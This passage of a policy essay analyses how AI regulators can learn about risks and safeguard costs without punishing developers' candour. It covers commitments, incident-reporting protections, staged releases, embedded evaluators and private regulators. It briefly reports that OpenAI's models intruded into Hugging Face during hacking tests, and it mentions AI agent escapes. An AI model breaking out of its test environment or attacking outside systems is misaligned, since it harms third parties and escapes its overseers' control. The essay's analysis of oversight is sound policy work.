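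The same example shows how much permanence matters for a first standard. Suppose the regulator will learn after one year whether safeguards cost 2 or 6 per unit, so that the right standard is either 8 or 4. If it can move the standard both ways, it should start at 6, the best compromise for the first year. If it can only tighten, it risks being stuck with too strict a standard forever. It then chooses the starting standard $s$ that minimises

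$$\frac{(s-6)^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\times 9 \times \frac{(s-4)^2}{2}$$

The first part is the loss from departing from the best compromise in the first year. The second is the loss in all later years if safeguards turn out to be expensive, which has a 50% chance. The 9 is the total weight of those later years when each counts for 90% of the one before. The best starting point is about 4.4, so a regulator that can't loosen its rules should start with a much weaker rule.

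This reasoning changes if an accident is irreversible too. A weak rule in the first year might allow an attack that no later rule could undo, so the regulator would have to weigh one permanent mistake against another. Acharya and Ortner's model also suggests that early rules have an advantage, because a developer may be more willing to reveal its costs while the danger is still low.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a middle course that begins with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and has regulators closely supervise how companies apply them. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. Broad principles are less likely to lock in a bad design, and they suit a regulator that knows less than the companies. But they leave the regulator a lot of discretion, so developers learn little about what it will demand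 next. If developers expect the regulator to turn their own practices into the later rules, the ratchet effect returns.

California tried both a specific AI law and general business law in 2026. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53 instead. State officials concluded that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047. The state still sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. This supports Dickinson's point that old laws can apply to new technology, but the lawsuit came four months after the intrusion, and a court will decide only afterwards how careful OpenAI should have been.

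### What happened to the companies that disclosed

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 offer a test of whether governments punish candour.

Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to its chief executive. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, and quoted its announcement when describing them. They also asked it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could do so safely. Stopping would have reduced the risk of another escape, but OpenAI would also have learned less about how dangerous its models were.

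The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. California opened a formal investigation in September, served its own subpoena around 1 October, and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

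California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make the company give up any profits from misconduct, and fine it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the requested fine at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It also notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 or so incidents in the complaint. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total only about $400,000, while the other orders could cost the company far more.

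The European Commission has moved more slowly. It requested information from both companies in October and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials plan to open formal proceedings in December or January, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

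#### Punishment for the incident or for the admission

OpenAI's case is a poor test of whether candour itself brings punishment. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret for long. Several states had also been investigating OpenAI since June over its handling of user data, children's safety and advertising. In its complaint, California also accuses the company of withholding information.

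If other companies have had similar incidents and kept quiet, their silence has so far protected them from a similar suit.

Anthropic is a better test because its disclosure was more clearly voluntary. California's lawsuit doesn't name Anthropic, but the Commission's inquiries include it. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that a few days before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development. That suit is based on a general claim that the companies can't control their systems, so it's hard to attribute to any one company's disclosure.

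By early December, Anthropic's candour had led to official questions and the prospect of a European investigation, but no fine. This penalty was modest, though probably still greater than if the company had stayed silent. Lawyers at another developer could reasonably advise against searching its old test records without a good reason.

These reactions combine two ways disclosure can hurt a developer. Investigations and fines punish a company for what it did, while the bills in Congress could raise the standard that every developer has to meet. Only the second is the ratchet effect, and a regulator would need to make different promises to address each.

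Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the main goal of policy should be rapid disclosure, and that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they fear automatic punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where companies often find defects that nobody else can see. Parker thinks companies need incentives to disclose and correct such defects, and credible consequences if they don't.

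### Promises that could make candour safer

#### Delaying the next revision

A regulator that must eventually tighten a standard may still be able to choose when. Heyes models an agency that announces in advance how long it will wait to tighten the standard after someone invents a cheaper way to comply. The regulated firm and an outside engineering company then both try to invent one.

The first made-up example, where each unit of safeguards is worth 12 to the public, shows the effect a delay can have. The right standard is 4 with the old technology, at a cost to the firm of 24, and rises to 12 with the new technology.

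If the firm invents the new technology and the standard stays at 4, its costs fall from 24 to 8. Once the regulator raises the standard to 12, its costs rise to 72. Ignoring research costs and outside inventors, the firm gains only if the delay before that increase lasts more than three-quarters of the technology's useful life. With a delay that long, the public loses 24, half of what the invention could have been worth.

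The firm's calculation changes if an outsider can invent the new technology. After the standard rises to 12, the firm would have to spend 216 to meet it with the old technology, so the inventor could charge up to 144 for the new one, compared with only 16 before the rise. Prompt tightening therefore encourages outsiders to invent, and the firm does its own research for fear of having to pay them. Heyes finds that in equilibrium a longer delay reduces outside research but can either increase or reduce the firm's own. A delay suits AI best where only the developers can build a safeguard, for example because building it requires access to the model's internal workings.

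The drawback is that a delay prolongs the public's exposure to dangers that are already known. If one developer shows that it can cheaply stop its model from helping with chemical weapons, a one-year delay means other developers don't have to do the same for another year. The regulator could exempt severe dangers from the delay, as American nuclear regulators do, but developers would then have no assurance about the safeguards that matter most.

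#### Threatening to regulate

*Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) studies a government that threatens a strict rule and softens the threat as the firm makes progress. Its example is a German environment minister who threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars scrapped in Germany each year. Volkswagen and others hurried to develop efficient ways to dismantle them.

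In their model, the firm decides each period whether to pay for research that may fail. Suppose the research costs 9 a year and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 10 the following year, which the firm discounts to 9. The research returns only 4.5 on average, so the firm wouldn't normally do it. But if a strict rule would cost an unprepared firm 20, the research becomes worthwhile once the chance that the government imposes the rule reaches about 9% each year. If the research costs 6, a chance of about 2% is enough.

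Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné find that the government's best threat weakens or disappears after the firm completes the first stage of its research. Progress therefore leads to more lenient treatment of the firm, whereas under the ratchet effect it leads to a stricter standard. But their model assumes the government can see the firm's progress. In practice, an AI developer could exaggerate its progress to avoid a rule.

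The threat also must be believable. The more the government wants a successful domestic technology, the less research the firm does, because it expects the government to wait. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné describe governments that care too openly about competitiveness as "taken hostage". The Trump administration has made American dominance in AI a main aim, so developers might doubt that it would impose a rule before they were ready.

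While the threat is pending, no rule protects anyone. In one of the cases studied, the government waits as long as the firm needs to finish its research, which could be a very long time. For a danger that already exists, waiting could be worse than imposing an imperfect rule.

#### Standards with an end date

A fixed-term standard stays the same for a set period, after which the regulator may revise it. The delay is little help to a developer that fears a permanent increase. In the table's example, two extra years without a revision reduce the cost of candour only from 36 to about 29. If the information would matter for only three years, the same two years reduce the cost from 9.8 to 2.9. Fixed terms therefore help most with facts that soon go out of date, such as the cost of a particular filter.

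Like Japan's television makers, developers would still have a reason to announce their progress just after a revision. If someone discovers a serious danger early in a two-year term, the regulator would have to break its promise or leave the danger in place for longer than many AI models stay in use.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless the legislature renews it. This works against the ratchet because the rule's supporters have to persuade the legislature again. In the table, a stricter standard that expires after three years costs a candid developer 9.8 instead of 36, but the saving shrinks if the developer expects the legislature to renew the rule.

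Unlike a delay, a sunset clause lets the government act on a danger immediately. But a rule that is still needed can expire if the legislature is deadlocked. In July 2023, American rules on security at high-risk chemical plants lapsed after Congress failed to renew them, even though the danger that terrorists might steal chemicals remained.

#### Protecting companies that report incidents

A government can also promise not to punish a company for an incident that the company reports voluntarily. American pilots can generally avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a NASA-run programme, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

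The main advantage of this approach is that the regulator can still order an immediate repair of a known danger, even though it gives up the fine. However, it weakens deterrence, because a careless company might report an incident only to avoid punishment. A scheme for AI could exclude reckless behaviour, preserve victims' right to compensation and impose heavier penalties on companies that conceal incidents.

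Protection from liability can also go too far. In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project gave it little chance of passing, according to a Wired article quoted by SoylentNews. The bill would have rewarded publication but reduced the incentive to look for problems. In the earlier example, a developer tests for a dangerous ability only if it expects to pay more than 17.5% of the damage from an accident, and it would have paid nothing for any accident the bill covered.

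A promise to waive the fine also leaves the ratchet effect in place. The regulator still learns from the report, and may decide that every developer needs stricter safeguards. Those safeguards could cost a company planning several more generations of models much more than the fine.

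## How a regulator can learn without relying on the developer's candour

Protecting companies that report their own incidents helps only if they decide to report. A regulator can also write a rule that works without the developer's private information, or get that information from someone else. Either would undermine the argument's fourth premise, that nothing else brings the information out in time.

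### Rules that work despite the developer's secrets

#### Testing on a few users first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why taxing a developer for the harm it does to others, as economists often recommend, falls short when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. In their model, a developer can release a system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users to learn how harmful it is. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and only the developer knows by how much.

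If the regulator charges for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases systems that the regulator would have held back. A developer that expects no harm ignores the charge. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. But to get the right result, it would have to charge optimistic developers more, so they would all pretend to be pessimistic to avoid the higher charge.

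Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first allows either a full release or a test with a maximum number of users. After seeing the results, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. Every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the regulator allows, so they all choose the maximum, whatever their private opinions. The outcome is the best one for society, judged by the regulator's own view of the risks.

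This regulator doesn't have to keep a promise, because it decides what to do in the second stage only after seeing the results. But in this model the developer keeps secret an opinion that the regulator doesn't want to use, whereas the ratchet effect involves facts that the regulator would use, such as the low cost of a safeguard.

The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results and that the developer can withdraw a system after releasing it. An open-weight developer can't withdraw a system once people have downloaded it. A limit on users also wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke in during the company's own tests.

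#### Free development up to a limit

Developing a technology can itself cause harm that nobody can undo. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns privately about dangers and benefits as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. Given the same information, the developer always wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator would. The paper looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns.

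A regulator can achieve this with a simple rule under which the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, develops freely up to a set limit, and then has to stop. For AI, the limit might be an amount of computation used in training.

Below the limit, a developer stops only if it has learned something discouraging. Because the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator is, the regulator would want it to stop too. But a charge that rose with each step could make the developer stop when continuing was better for everyone.

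The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough for it to continue but not enough for the regulator to want it to. They show that without a hard limit the possible harm can grow without bound, even if the regulator taxes every step. But the limit also stops a developer that has strong evidence its technology is safe. No payment scheme lets the regulator distinguish the two kinds of optimism and still gives the same guarantee.

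The rule depends on the regulator's promise not to loosen it. A developer that reaches the limit has evidently found nothing bad enough to make it stop. This is good news, so the regulator will be tempted to raise the limit, and if developers expect that, the limit no longer protects anyone. Ending the ratchet effect requires the opposite promise, not to tighten the rule. Governments usually find a promise not to loosen a rule easier to keep, although they have loosened several AI rules since 2025.

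*Technology Speed Limits* includes an extension in which the limit moves as the regulator's own beliefs change. This adaptive limit avoids the need for a promise, but Koh and Sanguanmoo treat what the regulator learns as outside the developer's control. If the regulator learned mainly from the developer's incident reports, a developer that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to leave information out of them.

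#### An entry fee that unsafe developers won't pay

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules under which unsafe providers choose to stay out of the market. Each provider pays a fee to enter. The regulator then tests the provider's system from the outside, and the results determine how much the licence lets the provider earn, up to a maximum. The provider knows how its system tends to perform, but every test uses a limited sample, so an unsafe system sometimes passes.

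Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence is worth 100 to any provider that passes. A provider then gains from applying only if its chance of passing is above 15%.

| Test | Unsafe provider's chance of passing | Safe provider's chance of passing | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 90% | Both |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | Only the safe provider |
| Very strict | 2% | 12% | Neither |

The regulator only has to choose a test that an unsafe system passes no more than 15% of the time and a safe system passes more often. It doesn't need to know which providers have safe systems.

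Singh and colleagues prove that such a rule exists only for some safety requirements. Roughly, any random mixture of systems that fail the requirement must also fail it. (A set of probabilities with this property is called a credal set if it also includes its own boundary.)

A requirement to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests in both chemistry and biology does not meet this condition. Suppose one model refuses every chemistry request but only 60% of biology requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but if the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system refuses 80% in each field and passes, although neither model has improved. Someone who keeps repeating a request that one of the models would answer will soon reach that model.

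The regulator can close this gap by requiring an average of more than 87.5% across the two fields, which no mixture of failing models can reach. But this threshold would also exclude an honest provider whose single model refuses 80% in both. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists of several requirements usually have this problem, and AI safety rules typically cover several dangers.

In one of their experiments, providers offered software that identifies birds in photographs. A program that relied on the background of each picture didn't earn back its fee of 15, while one trained to avoid this shortcut earned the maximum of 250. Frontier models are very different from a bird classifier, and their worst failures may be too rare to show up in a sample. The method also requires providers to know how safe their systems are, and AI developers don't always know this. A fee large enough to deter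 a big company could also keep small ones out.

Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator will keep to the licence terms it has set, but in practice it would be tempted to change them. If only safe providers apply, the regulator can infer that every applicant expects to pass comfortably, and it may raise the requirement the following year. A provider that foresees this has less reason to apply, or to show how easily it passes.

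### Outsiders who can look inside

All three rules depend on facts the regulator can check for itself, either test results or how far development has gone. The most direct way to check them is to use government testers. The UK AI Security Institute already tests leading models, but Hadfield and Clark (2026) note in *Regulatory Markets* that neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to use the government's tests.

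Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. However, developers compile the question banks themselves. Private companies in China must also have an internal Communist Party organisation, which gives the state a direct view of their work. Western governments have to respect companies' autonomy much more, so they have relied on access that developers grant.

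#### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. Later that month President Trump presented a one-page voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026), but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

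Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

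Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | About as much as an employee | Similar to the second level |

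Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

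Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners are there by law and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish may worry about whether the company will invite it back.

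OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for much less.

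#### Employees who talk

An evaluator inside a company learns much from the staff, so it matters whether they feel free to talk. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

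OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. The two accounts may describe the same events, since information that helps an evaluator judge a risk is often confidential. Public evidence doesn't show whether the employees broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI punished them for being too candid. Either way, the effect on other employees could be similar unless the company tells them clearly what they may share. METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would help.

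The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They do not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. An employee who has noticed something worrying but not obviously catastrophic may therefore be safer not telling METR.

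#### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund. METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money for their first trials inside Anthropic. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. METR can afford this for now. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and donors may lose interest.

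Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor that published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Outside funding reduces that worry, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

#### Dangers rather than costs

At Anthropic, the fourth premise is much weaker for dangerous abilities and incidents than it was a year earlier. METR doesn't have to wait for an announcement or an accident, and it can publish what it finds. But newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so METR may learn less from the same access over time.

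METR publishes assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but these may not reveal what safeguards cost. An evaluator could report that a filter works well without mentioning that it adds only 1% to computing costs, and Anthropic treats details of its computation as commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators are therefore much better at uncovering hidden dangers than at revealing that a safeguard is inexpensive, although the ratchet effect in its strict sense concerns hidden low costs.

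#### Comparing developers with each other

A regulator can learn what safeguards cost by comparing companies. If Anthropic runs a filter with 1% extra computation, Google will struggle to argue that a similar filter would require 20%. Economists call this yardstick competition. In its purest form, the regulator bases each company's standard only on what the others achieve, so a company that reveals a cheap safeguard makes its rivals' standards stricter but not its own.

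This would remove the direct penalty for candour, but a handful of companies could still agree to keep quiet, as American carmakers allegedly did. The regulator would also have to promise to ignore what it knows about the company it is regulating. If Anthropic's filter has an overhead of 1% and every other developer's has an overhead of 20%, a regulator that kept this promise would have to excuse Anthropic from using its own filter.

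The comparison works best for safeguards that cost every developer about the same, so it says little about developers of open-weight models.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Governments may not have the skills to inspect AI developers themselves. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators instead. Clark works at Anthropic, which any such system would regulate. The government would set the required result, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. Private regulators would work out how to test for it, and every developer would have to hire one of them. A private regulator that didn't achieve the required result could lose its licence.

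Developers can switch between regulators, so the regulators have to compete. They are supposed to compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency, because the government requires the same results from all of them. Hadfield and Clark argue that the prospect of profit would attract investment in better testing methods, which government agencies are badly placed to develop. The government would also have fewer organisations to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators where there might be 1,000 companies.

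That last advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, because the strictest rules cover so few companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market. A slightly larger group might support several private regulators, but each would depend heavily on a few large clients.

American lawmakers have taken up a version of the idea. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has said it supports this provision. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. California's governor signed two related laws in September. One sets up a framework for such organisations, and the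 other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

Letting developers choose among private regulators could weaken the ratchet effect, as competition between firms did in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. If a regulator set a stricter requirement after learning that a safeguard was cheap, the developer could move to another regulator. But regulators that want to keep their clients may, like most of the competing firms in the experiment, stop acting on what they learn, and then the developer's candour does little for safety.

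#### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition for clients will make auditors lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor. An agency that was too strict lost business straight away, while the penalties for being too generous came years later and never threatened its survival.

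Hadfield and Clark discuss the same failure but draw a different lesson. They point out that the agencies faced no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. In the system Hadfield and Clark propose, the government would check the results and could revoke a licence. They add that oversight needs money, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of inadequate supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration.

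Oversight is enough only if auditors believe the threat of closure. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. If only three private regulators could assess frontier models, a government would hesitate to close one for the same reason. This is another problem of limited commitment, but here the government fails to carry out a threat when it should.

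Some errors in regulating AI are also hard to see. A government can compare car-safety regulators by counting accidents, but it can't easily count the biological attacks that a better test would have prevented. A lenient auditor could keep a perfect record until the first disaster.

One remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the several hundred factories in the study, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories polluted less.

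The experiment changed several things at once, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is also far easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But the study suggests that auditors respond strongly to who selects and pays them.

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. It would remove competition for clients, but the government could instead reward auditors for accuracy, for example by paying more to those who find dangers that a second team confirms. Auditors would still have a reason to improve their methods without having one to please the developer.

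### Why the regulator still needs to make promises

A developer gains less from hiding information when the regulator has an independent source. In the earlier example, where a low-cost developer saved 4 by concealing its costs, an inspector with a 50% chance of discovering them would halve the expected saving. But the inspector's findings can also justify a stricter standard. This problem did not arise in the Gujarat study because the limits stayed the same, so an honest audit only made factories obey existing rules.

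Hadfield and Clark see a similar risk in their own proposal. After a serious accident, legislators may take over from the private regulators and dictate detailed rules. Companies that expect this may be less willing to cooperate with their private regulator in the meantime.

Even if a developer can't hide a cheap safeguard, it can still choose not to invent one. In the same example, suppose research costing the equivalent of 10 a year would cut a developer's cost per unit of safeguards from 6 to 2. The research is worth 24 a year to society.

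| What the regulator does | Developer's yearly cost before the research | Developer's yearly cost after it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the cost and keeps the standard at 6 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Always learns the cost and adjusts the standard | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Always learns the cost but has promised to keep the standard at 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

The developer does the research if the regulator is ignorant, but not if the regulator is well informed and free to raise the standard in response. Better inspection stops the developer from hiding the safeguard, but also removes its reason to develop it. If a well-informed regulator promises to leave the standard alone for a time, the research is worthwhile again. The public then has to accept a standard of 4 until the promise expires, although everyone can see that 8 would be better.
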